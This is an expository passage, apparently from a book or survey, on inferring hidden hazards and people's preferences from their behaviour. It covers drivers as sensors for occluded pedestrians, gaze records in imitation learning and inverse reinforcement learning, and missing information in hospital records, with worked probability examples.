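A learner that already knows roughly what drivers want can treat an action it can't otherwise explain as evidence about the world, much as people used the path of the student on the campus to infer what the student had seen. For example, a learner in a car following another past the parked van can't see behind the van, but if the brake lights in front come on for no visible reason, the learner can infer that there may be a hazard there.

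### The following car

Suppose there is a hazard behind the van on 10% of passes. Drivers brake 95% of the time when there is a hazard and 5% of the time when there is none. If the driver in front brakes, the probability of a hazard is

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

Now suppose a fifth of drivers also brake by habit on half of all clear passes. Drivers as a group then brake on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 14% of clear passes, and braking raises the probability of a hazard only to 0.43. Braking is weaker evidence of a hazard when the learner is uncertain about the driver's preferences.

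When the driver in front does not brake, the probability of a hazard falls to about 0.6% in both cases, because even someone who brakes too often is unlikely to drive on past a hazard.

If a collision is 20 times as bad as braking, the following car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above 0.05. It should brake at both 0.43 and 0.68, so the useful information comes from drivers who keep going. Without the habitual brakers, a car that copies the driver in front loses 0.14 per pass from braking and 0.1 from collisions, or 0.24 in total, compared with 1 for the blind car that always brakes. For a pothole that is twice as bad as braking, the threshold would be 0.5, and whether the car should brake would depend on how often other drivers brake out of habit.

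The result also depends on how common hazards are. With the original braking rates, braking would raise the probability of a hazard to 95% if hazards were present on half of all passes, but only to 16% if they were present on 1%.

### Drivers as sensors

Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, built this idea into the maps that robots use. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and gives each a probability of being occupied. Their program updates the cells that the robot cannot see from what a nearby driver does:

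P(occupied | action) = P(action | occupied) × P(occupied) / P(action)

Engineers can work out the first term on the right from physics when the sensor is a laser scanner, but they have to learn it from data when a driver serves as the sensor. Five people each drove for about an hour in a simulator, approaching a crosswalk where a pedestrian might step out from behind a bus stop, which gave 1,440 encounters. The program sorted the drivers' speed, acceleration and distance from the crosswalk into ten typical patterns, and counted how often each pattern occurred when a given cell was occupied or empty.

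The researchers then added a second car whose view of the pedestrian was blocked by the driver's car. The map's average error, measured as its distance from the true scene, was 0.169, compared with 1.085 for a standard map that ignored the driver's actions. The pedestrian appeared in half of the trials, so braking was much stronger evidence of a pedestrian than it would be on most streets.

A test on video clips of real crosswalks gave more mixed results. The task was to locate a hidden pedestrian, starting with the same probability for every hidden position.

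| What the driver was doing | Score for the pedestrian's true position |
|---|---|
| Before considering the driver | 0.064 |
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped driver quadrupled the probability that the program gave to the hidden pedestrian's true position, but a fast-moving driver cut it to about a thirtieth. Afolabi and colleagues had few examples of drivers moving at a steady speed near a hidden pedestrian, and they say that a steady speed gives little information anyway. The program still became more confident that the pedestrian was somewhere else, even though a driver who has not noticed a pedestrian looks the same as one with a clear road.

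The same action can also have several causes. A driver at a steady speed may be on an open road or in moving traffic, and a map that averages the two matches neither. In *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021), Itkina, Mun and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to turn one second of a driver's movement into a set of possible maps, each with its own probability. They used overhead recordings of a real junction without traffic lights, which showed what each vehicle blocked from the others' view. The table gives the share of hidden cells that each method classified correctly.

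| Method | All cells | Free cells | Occupied cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.660 |
| Afolabi and colleagues' method, adapted for several drivers | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.834 |
| The same with a mixture model | 0.663 | 0.660 | 0.838 |

The network did better overall but worse on occupied cells. These figures imply that only 1 or 2% of the hidden cells were occupied, so a map that marked every cell as free would have scored about 98% and been useless. For a car waiting to pull out, missing a vehicle is usually worse than a false alarm. The network also did better on a measure of how well the map captured the overall layout.

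*Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) extends the approach to robots that move among pedestrians. The clues include people slowing down or taking a detour to avoid someone the robot cannot see.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *Don't double it*, Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier model, SceneInformer, produced many false alarms. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the points it marked as occupied really were (a precision of 0.0184), and it often marked a cluster of points around one hidden vehicle. To reduce these errors, their own model, MatchInformer, learns to match each hidden road user with a single point.

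Rothenhäusler and colleagues scored both models on driving data from Waymo, using a measure that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With errors of up to two metres allowed, MatchInformer scored between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on how many vehicles blocked the view, and SceneInformer between 0.18 and 0.27. Some of this success may come from memory, because the models also track vehicles that were visible a moment earlier. The paper illustrates two scenes, each with a car that had never been in view. Both models missed the car in one scene and gave some probability to its position in the other.

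Other recent work uses vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, collected 523 driving scenarios in which a clue, such as a car braking, appeared before the hazard itself was visible. The median gap was 1.63 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 23 metres.

Liu and colleagues trained seven small models on these scenarios, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1. For the largest Qwen model, the score for choosing a suitable action rose from 0.60 to 0.81, but the score for identifying the hazard rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The score for avoiding unsupported claims about hazards rose from 0.04 to 0.26, so such claims remained common. Liu and colleagues note that a car may brake for a traffic signal or because of the car in front.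 But experts had selected scenarios in which a hazard followed, so the data can't show much about how often drivers brake when no hazard follows. This is the rate that changed from 5% to 14% in the following-car calculation.

In *What's Hidden Matters*, Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) study hidden road users who would change the car's plan if it could see them. They selected 1,250 scenes by calculating how much the planned route would change. GPT-5 then labelled the evidence for each hidden road user, which could include other people's reactions. The best untrained model got 44% of the labels right on average, and small models trained on these scenes did better than much larger untrained ones. GPT-5 was given what was hidden and where, so its labels are explanations after the fact. A model that matches them may not have found the evidence that made the hidden road user predictable.

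Cars that can communicate may need to infer less. In *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026), a car that detects an important blind spot asks the vehicle blocking its view what is there.

### The circularity

A car needs to know how another driver would act with and without a hazard to use that driver's braking as evidence. In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) use IRL to learn drivers' cost functions from demonstrations, then use a softmax model with these cost functions to infer whether there is a pedestrian the car cannot see.

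In a simulation, a human driver's car blocked an automated car's view of a crosswalk. An aggressive planner ignored the possibility of a pedestrian, and when one appeared it braked hard but still failed to give way. A conservative planner slowed down even when nobody was crossing. The new planner slowed down when the human driver did and otherwise kept its speed. The simulation covered a single scenario, and the driver responded to pedestrians as the planner's model predicted.

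For the IRL step, Sun and colleagues assume "no perception uncertainties", so the driver's view of the world matches the recorded state. IRL takes that state as given when inferring the rewards, and the car then uses those rewards to infer the state, so an error in either step carries over to the other.

Suppose the car used the rewards from the first worked example, where the learner explained all the braking by preferences. Under those rewards, braking would be equally likely with and without a pedestrian, so seeing the driver brake would leave the probability of a pedestrian at 10%.

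Afolabi, Itkina and their colleagues avoid this circularity by learning drivers' responses from data that include the hidden area. The car needs the full view only during training, but the method assumes that drivers respond the same way on the roads where the car later uses it.

### Inferring goals and hidden objects together

*Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for inferring a driver's goal and a hidden object at the same time. In one example, a car stops and leaves a gap in front of it. The driver may be letting the automated car in, or may be waiting to turn because of an oncoming vehicle that a building hides from the automated car.

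For every combination of goal g and hidden object z, their program calculates the cost c* of the driver's best route, and the cost c⁺ of the route so far plus the best way to finish it. The likelihood of the observed driving is

L = exp(β(c* − c⁺))

where β has the same role as α in the softmax rule. The program multiplies this by the prior probabilities of the goal and the object. A pause that wastes time on an empty road costs the driver nothing extra if an oncoming vehicle makes it necessary.

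The following-car example shows why the two inferences must be made together. After the driver brakes, the probability of a hazard is 0.43, and the probability that the driver is a habitual braker has risen from 0.20 to 0.49. The probability that both are true is 0.09, not the 0.21 that multiplying them would give, because once the driver has braked, each explanation makes the other less likely. If the following car then sees that the road was clear, the probability of a habitual braker rises to 0.71. If it sees a hazard, the probability returns to 0.20.

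Hanna and colleagues tested the joint method in four simulated scenarios, each with two possible goals and one possible hidden object, which had a prior probability of 0.1. In one scenario, a learner that ignored hidden objects assigned high probability to the wrong goal. In versions without a hidden object, a learner given a fixed, wrong goal inferred an object that wasn't there. The joint method made neither mistake. It also had fewer collisions than a planner that used only the most probable explanation and so could ignore a less likely but dangerous one.

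The joint method still needs a known cost function for driving and a list of possible goals and objects. It also assumes that drivers have good reasons for what they do. In a scenario from *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a car on the main road has been stationary for some time. The automated car infers that a hidden vehicle must be blocking the stationary car's path, and turns through the gap in front of that car. This inference could be wrong, since a driver who had stopped to read a message would leave the same gap.

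### Alternating between the two

A learner given neither the rewards nor the hidden state could guess one, use it to estimate the other, and repeat. Suppose drivers actually brake 95% of the time when there is a hazard and 5% when there isn't, so they brake on 14% of passes. One learner starts with the correct rates, and after seeing a driver brake, it puts the probability of a hazard at 0.68. Another starts by overestimating how often drivers brake out of habit, and puts the probability at 0.43. Each learner labels every pass as hazard or no hazard, whichever is more probable, then estimates new rates from those labels.

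The learner with the correct rates labels every pass with braking as hazardous. It concludes that drivers always brake for hazards and never otherwise, so it treats braking as proof of a hazard. The learner that suspects habit labels every pass as clear. It concludes that there are no hazards and that drivers brake on 14% of passes out of habit, so it ignores braking. More passes of the same kind would not correct either learner.

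A learner can avoid this by keeping the probabilities instead of choosing a label, but that alone is not enough to find the true braking rates. If the learner knows that hazards are present on 10% of passes and sees braking on 14%, the data fit braking rates of 95% with a hazard and 5% without, but also 14% and 14%, or 5% and 15%. Re-estimating leaves each of these pairs unchanged, so the result depends on the starting guess.

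Alternating works better when the learner has evidence about the hidden state that doesn't come from the behaviour it is trying to explain. Shahryari and Doshi's intruder robot, for example, alternated between estimating the patroller's route and reward, and the sounds gave it separate evidence about the route. Similarly, the following car will often see behind the van a moment after the driver brakes. Some 200 such passes would include about 20 hazards, easily enough to tell a braking rate of 95% from one of 14%. This check can also miss a hazard, since a pedestrian might step back before the following car arrives.

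### Observers who copy one another

If two drivers brake independently, the probability of a hazard rises to 0.98, using the original rates. If the second driver cannot see behind the van and brakes only because of the brake lights in front, the probability stays at 0.68. If the second driver looks for a hazard half the time and otherwise copies the first, it rises to 0.80. If this last kind of driver does not brake after the first one has, the probability falls back to 0.10. A driver who was copying would have braked, so this one must have looked and found nothing, which cancels the evidence from the first driver's braking.

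Itkina and colleagues describe a junction where four drivers have all stopped while a hidden vehicle passes. Their program infers from each driver that there is something ahead and combines the results as if the drivers were independent. But one of the four is behind two of the others and might have stopped because of them. With the braking rates above, four independent drivers would raise the probability of a hazard to over 99.99%. If three of the drivers were only copying the other one, the probability would be 68%.

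Itkina and colleagues combine evidence from several drivers with a method that becomes more confident when the drivers agree. A plain average, which does not, did about as well overall, with an accuracy of 0.721 compared with 0.722, and better on occupied cells, with 0.693 compared with 0.660. Itkina and colleagues suggest that this may be due to where the hidden areas lie, but double counting could also contribute, since their method treats each driver as fresh evidence. Hanna and colleagues do the same when they use the belief from one vehicle as the starting point for the next.

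To avoid double counting, the learner has to work out which drivers could see the hazard and which could see the other drivers. After the first driver reacts, a driver approaching from the opposite direction usually provides better additional evidence than one in the same queue. Drivers can also make the same mistake without copying each other, for example if they all brake for a plastic bag.

Economists have studied copying in long sequences of people. *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) describes information cascades, in which a person's best choice may no longer depend on their own information. People who join a cascade make the agreement look stronger without adding evidence. But *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) cites Weizsäcker's (2010) analysis of 13 experiments, in which people gave too little weight to what others did. This can help those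 who come later, since people who rely on their own information reveal more of it.

Private tastes make the problem harder, because an observer has to separate what others know from what they like (*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, 2021). *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) models people who receive some private information at the start and then learn only by watching one another. If they are even slightly wrong about how tastes vary in the population, they can all become certain of the same false conclusion, whatever the truth is.

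Suppose everyone is convinced that a new product has a certain quality. Given this belief, their real tastes determine how many people buy it, and the tastes they imagine others have determine how many buyers they expect. In general, the belief can last only if the two numbers match, and the product's true quality affects neither of them. By contrast, someone who keeps receiving outside evidence and slightly misreads it ends up only slightly wrong.

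Frick and colleagues also find that learning is less fragile when there are fewer possible states of the world. With a fixed, finite number of states, people still learn the truth if their error about others' tastes is small enough. There either is or isn't a hazard behind the van, so a group of drivers could learn which is true despite some error about one another's habits. They could tolerate much less error if they had to work out exactly how dangerous the road was.

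## Gaze and sensor records as evidence of what was seen

When the driver in front brakes beside the parked van, the following car cannot determine from the brake lights whether the driver saw a hazard or brakes there out of habit. A record of where the driver was looking would help, and several kinds of sensor can provide at least part of that record.

### What each kind of record can establish

An eye tracker shows where the eyes pointed. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four people playing 20 video games for a total of 117 hours. The tracker's average error at the end of a session was 0.40 degrees, or about half a centimetre on the screen.

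Head position is a coarser guide, because people often move their eyes without turning their heads. In *Investigating the correspondence between driver head position and glance location*, Lee, Muñoz and colleagues (2018) tried to tell from head rotation alone whether drivers were looking at the road or at the controls in the middle of the dashboard. Their best method was right 83% of the time, and smaller shifts of gaze were harder to detect. They also cite a simulator study by Talamonti and colleagues, in which drivers turned their heads for at least 93% of glances at the left mirror but no more than 65% at the rear-view mirror. A glance at a gap just beside the lane ahead would probably involve even less head movement.

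Zhang and colleagues stored each game image with the player's key press and decision time, the reward and the gaze positions. Even a complete log can match an action with the wrong image, because people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. In one example at full speed, the player responded 17 images after the one that prompted the action. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the game pause at every image until the player pressed a key.

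The learner's copy of the log may also contain less than the player saw. In *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), people played on a full-size screen, but the recordings kept only greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. Any detail lost when the image shrinks becomes the player's private observation.

A vehicle or robot log shows what the machine's sensors received. Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, used a car with an eye tracker and two forward-facing cameras that detected other road users. Combining the two records shows whether the driver's eyes landed on a particular cyclist, but misses any look before the cameras detected the cyclist. The log matches the demonstrator's view more closely when an operator controls a robot remotely and sees only its camera feed, because the log then includes everything the operator could see.

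None of these records shows what the person noticed or believed.

### What a look adds to the braking

After the driver in front brakes, the following car puts the probability of a hazard at 0.43, allowing for drivers who brake by habit. Suppose it also receives the driver's gaze record, and that drivers look towards the gap on 80% of passes with a hazard and 10% of the others. If looking tells us nothing about braking once we know whether there is a hazard, a recorded look raises the probability to

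0.43 × 0.8 / (0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

The look also lowers the probability that the driver is a habitual braker from 0.49 to 0.27. If the driver brakes without looking, that probability rises to 0.64, and the probability of a hazard drops to 0.14. The following car should still brake, because 0.14 is above its threshold of 0.05.

These figures hold only if habitual brakers look no more often than anyone else, but they may be cautious people who also check the gap. If they look on half of the clear passes on which they brake, a look raises the probability of a hazard only to 0.61.

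Learning algorithms use gaze in four main ways:

- As an observation: the learner uses each look to update its estimate of what the demonstrator believed.
- As a mask: the learner hides or dims the parts of its input that the demonstrator did not look at.
- As a training penalty: the designer penalises a neural network for responding to different parts of the image from those the demonstrator looked at.
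- As behaviour: the learner explains the eye movements themselves by a reward for looking in some places rather than others.

Only the use of gaze as an observation separates information from preference directly.

### Gaze as an observation

Choi and Kim's algorithms require the signals the demonstrator received. A gaze record provides some of this information by showing which parts of the scene the demonstrator could have seen in detail.

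Suppose a warning light sometimes makes the driver look down at the dashboard just before passing the van, whether or not anyone is behind it. On those passes, the driver knows only that a pedestrian is there 10% of the time, as if the van had no windows. The learner can use the gaze record to identify these passes. Whether the driver brakes on them shows whether the collision penalty is more or less than ten times the braking penalty.

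The learner can't use every pass without a look in this way. If drivers look on 80% of passes with a hazard and 10% of passes without one, something must be drawing their eyes to the gap, such as movement at the edge of their vision. Not looking is then evidence that there is no hazard. Leaving the braking aside, only 2.4% of passes without a look have a hazard.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a model that keeps maps of where a searcher believes objects are and updates them with each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one place. For the study, ten people searched 6,202 photographs for 18 kinds of object, making about 300,000 fixations. *MAAD* (2021) uses a noisy gaze record and a video of the road to estimate which parts of the scene a driver is aware of.

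Suitable data for drivers are limited. According to *From Scene to Object* (2026), most datasets show how gaze is spread over the scene, not which object the driver was looking at. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) describes a newer dataset that labels the object. It contains 373,488 pairs of images, each showing the driver's face and the road ahead, from 35 people who each drove for about an hour. A learner would also need records of braking and steering at the same moments to connect what drivers looked at with what they did.

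### Looking without seeing

The simplest way to infer people's beliefs from their gaze is to assume that they are aware of whatever they look at. Zhu, Misu and colleagues tested this assumption in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021), with 44 people who watched driving videos and moved a steering wheel and pedals as if they were driving. The video stopped eight times, the road users disappeared, and the participants had to say where the road users had been. This gave 1,232 cases, each pairing one participant with one road user.

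| Method of predicting awareness | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not aware" | 55.8% |
| Aware if the gaze stayed within 2.5 degrees for 120 milliseconds | 54.9% |
| Model trained to recognise fixations | 64.4% |
| Gaze with the object's position, size and time in view | 62.0% |
| The same with other properties, such as contrast and movement | 69.9% |
| The same with peripheral vision and short-term memory | 72.4% |

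The simple rule did slightly worse than ignoring gaze. Most of the later improvement came from adding properties of the road users, such as whether their path crossed the driver's, so the learner needs a record of the scene as well as of the driver's gaze. Even the best model was wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

Stapel and colleagues found a similar gap on real roads. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at busy junctions, then parked and tried to pick out from photographs the road users they had just met. They had looked within two degrees of 72.8% of the road users that mattered for the turn, but recognised only 36.1% of them. Their gaze did not predict which ones they would recognise. The test came about a minute after the junction, so some drivers may have noticed road users and then forgotten them.

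Forgetting can happen fast enough to affect the action itself. In the third simulator experiment in *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) stopped the simulation just as drivers pulled out in front of approaching vehicles and asked them what was coming. Sixteen of the 45 drivers failed to report a motorcycle. The eye tracker showed that 11 of them had looked straight at it, for about as long as they had looked at the motorcycles they did report. But they had last looked at it 2.2 seconds before pulling out, compared with 1.0 seconds for the reported ones, and had turned their heads more often in between.

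The evidence for forgetting is limited because it comes from only 11 such drivers. If drivers do forget, the learner has to model a belief that fades within seconds, whereas the agent in a POMDP forgets nothing relevant.

People can look at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not mention the gorilla, although 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

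Choosing experienced demonstrators may not help much, and it doesn't guarantee that they saw what they looked at. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance.

How often people miss a gorilla in a lung scan is a poor guide to how often drivers miss pedestrians, because drivers expect to meet pedestrians. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reserve the term "inattentional blindness" for unexpected objects, and argue that many medical studies do not show clearly whether it caused the errors they found. People do still miss pedestrians. In a study by Pammer and colleagues, described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people looked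 at pictures of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. Ten percent did not report a child running towards the road.

Even a low rate of misses makes a large difference to what the learner can infer. Suppose the eye tracker shows that the driver looked at a pedestrian behind the van and drove on. If looking always meant seeing, the driver would have to mind a collision less than braking. Now suppose one look in ten fails to register. A driver who looks and notices nobody puts the chance of a pedestrian at

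0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

Driving on is then the right choice for anyone who thinks a collision is up to 91 times as bad as braking. The learner would need to observe many such passes to tell a careless driver from one who occasionally fails to see someone.

### Seeing without looking

Conversely, people can be aware of things they have not looked at. In the following-car example, drivers brake on 95% of passes with a hazard but look on only 80%, so on at least 15% of these passes they brake without a recorded look.

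Drivers can notice things without looking directly at them. The review *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* cites evidence that drivers respond to a hazard before they fixate it. *Driving with Central Visual Field Loss II* (Bronstad, Albu and colleagues, 2015) compared seven people who had lost their central vision with seven who had normal sight. In a driving simulator, both groups detected nearly all the pedestrians, though those with central vision loss typically took 2.27 seconds instead of 1.17. In Stapel and colleagues' experiment, drivers recognised 18% of the road users that their gaze had never come within 10 degrees of, although a few of these may have been lucky guesses.

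*Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) found in virtual reality that the exact direction of a pedestrian's gaze predicted their movements better than labels such as "looked at the shuttle" or "did not look at the shuttle", so these labels discard useful information. The paper suggests that gaze direction may carry some information about what people see at the edge of their vision, but this is speculation, since eye trackers cannot measure peripheral perception.

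Eye trackers also miss information that reaches the driver in other ways, such as the sound of a child's voice behind the van or the memory of seeing a ball roll under it a few seconds earlier.

### Gaze as a mask or a training penalty

Most work on gaze in imitation learning tries to help a machine find the relevant part of an image. One method, attention-guided imitation learning (AGIL), gives a neural network two copies of each game image, one masked to show mainly where a person would look. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a gaze model to imitation learning improved performance in their games by 115%. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) adds a gate that switches the gaze map on or off.

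Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, found that part of AGIL's advantage over a standard imitator comes from having more adjustable parameters rather than from gaze. AGIL still did better when they fed the ordinary image into both halves of its network.

Their own method uses gaze only during training, as a penalty. It compares a map g of where a person would look with a map f of how strongly the network responds to each place:

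penalty = Σ g ln(g / f)

The sum runs over all places in the image. A place where nobody would look has g = 0 and adds nothing, so the network can still use it. Saran, Zhang and colleagues allowed this because people's decisions can be affected by things they remember but are not looking at.

With 15 minutes of recorded play per game, the penalty raised scores by an average of 95% over 20 games, compared with 10% for AGIL. The researchers also added the penalty to T-REX, a form of IRL that infers a reward from recordings ranked from worst to best. Agents trained on the new rewards did better in 15 of the 20 games. The average gain was 390%, but its standard error was 204 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

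Banayeeanzade and colleagues use a stricter penalty, which also discourages the network from responding to places the player did not look at. They want to prevent the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, an imitator could learn to brake when the light is on, even though the driver was looking at the traffic lights.

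They tested this on 15 games, each in its normal form and in a "confounded" form, where the image also shows the player's previous action. The table gives the average improvement over plain imitation.

| Method | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|
| AGIL's masked second image | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Penalty only for missing places the player looked at | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues' stricter penalty | 13.0% | 27.1% |
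| Hiding random objects during training, without gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Hiding random objects, with the stricter penalty | 21.9% | 29.3% |

In the normal games, a method that didn't use gaze did as well as the stricter penalty. Gaze made more difference when the image contained a misleading clue. In a driving simulator, the stricter penalty improved the driving score by about 8%.

The penalty from Saran, Zhang and colleagues raised scores by 95% in their own tests but by only about 1% in tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues. The two teams used different recordings and networks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that plain imitation did poorly on the *Atari-HEAD* recordings, which Saran, Zhang and colleagues had used, and a large percentage gain is easier to achieve from a low starting score.

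The stricter penalty relies on the player's gaze being unaffected by misleading clues, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. For example, a driver who glances at the dashboard light each time it comes on would teach the network to use the light.

Masks and penalties help a learner choose among things already in its record. They can't reveal the pedestrian behind the van, because the camera's picture of the van is the same whether or not anyone is there. A gaze penalty would make the network respond more strongly to the van, but the image still wouldn't show when to brake.

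Many of these studies also replace recorded gaze with predicted gaze. Saran, Zhang and colleagues used maps from a network trained to predict where people look in a game image. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) did the same for simulated robot tasks, after collecting a modest amount of human gaze data, and the robot consistently did better than one trained without gaze. Predicted gaze can show a machine what people usually find important, but because the network computes it from the recorded image, it adds nothing about what a particular person saw on a particular occasion.

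### Gaze as evidence of goals

In Stapel and colleagues' study, drivers' gaze predicted which road users were relevant to the turn, though not which ones the drivers would recognise. The drivers looked at 72.8% of the relevant road users and 27.8% of the others. People look at what they need for their task, so where they look is also evidence of what they are trying to do.

Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, used gaze to infer rewards. They asked people to show a robot where to put a ladle, either to the right of a bowl or to the left of a plate. Both instructions meant placing it in the gap between the bowl and the plate. The ladle's final position therefore did not show which instruction a person was following, but on average people looked longer at the object named in their instruction.

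The learner used Bayesian IRL with a gaze-based prior that favours reward functions that give more weight to the objects the person looked at longer. The researchers then moved the bowl and plate around in simulation and measured how much reward the robot lost by putting the ladle in the wrong place. With five video demonstrations, gaze reduced the loss from 0.678 to 0.046 when the instruction was about the bowl, and from 0.036 to 0.021 when it was about the plate. The average reduction was 67%, but it was only 54% when people taught the robot by moving its arm, probably because they kept glancing at the gripper. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) examines more systematically how the teaching device affects gaze.

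Both objects were in plain view, so Saran, Thomaz and colleagues could treat looks as evidence of the goal without considering what the person knew. At the van, a person may look both because they want to avoid a collision and because they need information. To separate these reasons, the learner can treat looking as an action people choose for what it reveals, like listening in the Tiger task.

Suppose that checking the gap takes the driver's attention off the rest of the road, which carries a penalty of 0.3 units, and that a look always reveals a pedestrian who is there. As before, the penalty for braking is 1 unit and a pedestrian is there on 10% of passes. If the penalty for a collision is C, a driver who doesn't look chooses the smaller expected loss, which is 1 for braking or 0.1C for driving on. A driver who looks brakes only when someone is there, so the expected loss is 0.1 for braking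 plus 0.3 for looking. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if C is at least 4. Once C exceeds 10, the benefit of looking stops growing because a driver who hadn't looked would brake anyway. A look can therefore show that the driver minds collisions, but not whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000.

The inference also depends on how often the driver expects pedestrians to be there. If the driver thinks they are there on just 2% of passes, looking is worthwhile only if C is at least 16.

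A learner that assigns a reward to looking itself can mistake this search for information for a preference. In *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning*, Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues (2020) recorded 16,184 fixations from people searching photographs for clocks or microwaves. Their learner inferred a separate reward for each target, and the reward for clocks was high along walls. This reward predicts the eye movements well, but people look at walls because clocks usually hang there. If they learned that the clock was on a desk, they would presumably look at the desk, but the learner would still predict a search of the walls. The model of Yang and colleagues also infers a reward for looking, but its belief maps let its predictions change during the search.

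Copying a demonstrator's gaze can still be useful if it gives the machine the same information. In one task in *TAVIS* (2026), a test of robots with movable heads, the human demonstrators look at a cue and then at the target. The trained robots do the same, so they see the cue themselves. A blind car that turned its camera towards the van whenever the driver would have looked there would gain nothing if the camera still couldn't see behind the van.

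Another option is to agree in advance on what a look means. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), an operator wearing camera glasses looks at an object and says a keyword, and the robot takes that object as its target. The keyword separates deliberate choices from ordinary glances. This suits someone giving instructions, but not a driver in traffic, who isn't trying to show the learner anything.

### Calibration and privacy

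Gaze records are less accurate on the road than in the laboratory. Engel and Flohr (2026), in *From Laboratory to Road*, asked one driver wearing eye-tracking glasses to look at the number plates of other cars. Over 41 scenes, the average error was 4.58 degrees. At 20 metres, this is about 1.6 metres, enough to confuse a look at a pedestrian with a look at the van. A correction based on indoor tests reduced the error to 1.10 degrees, or about 40 centimetres. The necessary correction changed between sessions, so a learner may need to recalibrate the glasses during the drive.

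These records are also sensitive, since they can include hours of video of a person's face and everything the person looked at. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) suggests using records of the objects drivers look at to investigate crashes and to support insurance schemes that monitor driving. An investigator who treats a look as proof of awareness could wrongly conclude that a driver noticed a motorcycle and pulled out anyway. Drivers who know that an insurer will check their gaze may also start looking where they think the insurer wants them to, which would make the record a worse guide to what they know and want.

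## Hospital and market records with missing information

Most records of professional decisions contain no gaze data, and nobody controlled what the decision-makers saw. A hospital database holds the measurements that staff entered and the treatments that doctors ordered, but not what a doctor noticed at the bedside. The true rewards are also unknown, so researchers cannot check inferred rewards against them as they could in a simulation. Researchers therefore ask narrower questions about these records, such as how much missing information it would take to make the decisions look sensible, or whether the decision-makers knew a particular fact.

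### Doctors and an unrecorded blood pressure

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which doctors choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Ordinary IRL therefore assigns Treatment B the higher reward and treats a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.

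The learner could instead conclude that the doctors are right and the data are incomplete. Benac and colleagues say the choice depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors' expertise more. Their method assumes the doctors are close to optimal and looks for the smallest change to the learner's picture of each patient that would make the recorded treatments look optimal. It does not try to recover the missing blood pressure.

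The method works in two phases. The learner first fits one reward function to all the patients, using only the recorded data. It then freezes this base reward and gives each episode, such as one patient's stay, its own adjustment:

reward in episode n = R(x, a) + Σ κ(x, k) z(n, k, a)

Here x is the recorded state and a is the action. The sum runs over a set of points k among the recorded states, and κ is close to 1 near point k and falls towards 0 further away. Each z raises or lowers the reward of one action in one neighbourhood, for one episode only. The learner incurs a penalty for every nonzero z, so it uses them only where the base reward predicts the wrong action. The average total size of the z values per episode measures how much information may be missing.

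Freezing the base reward prevents the learner from changing the common reward to its own advantage. If the learner could multiply z by an adjustable factor, the size of z would be meaningless, because a tiny z with a huge factor has the same effect as a large z with a small one.

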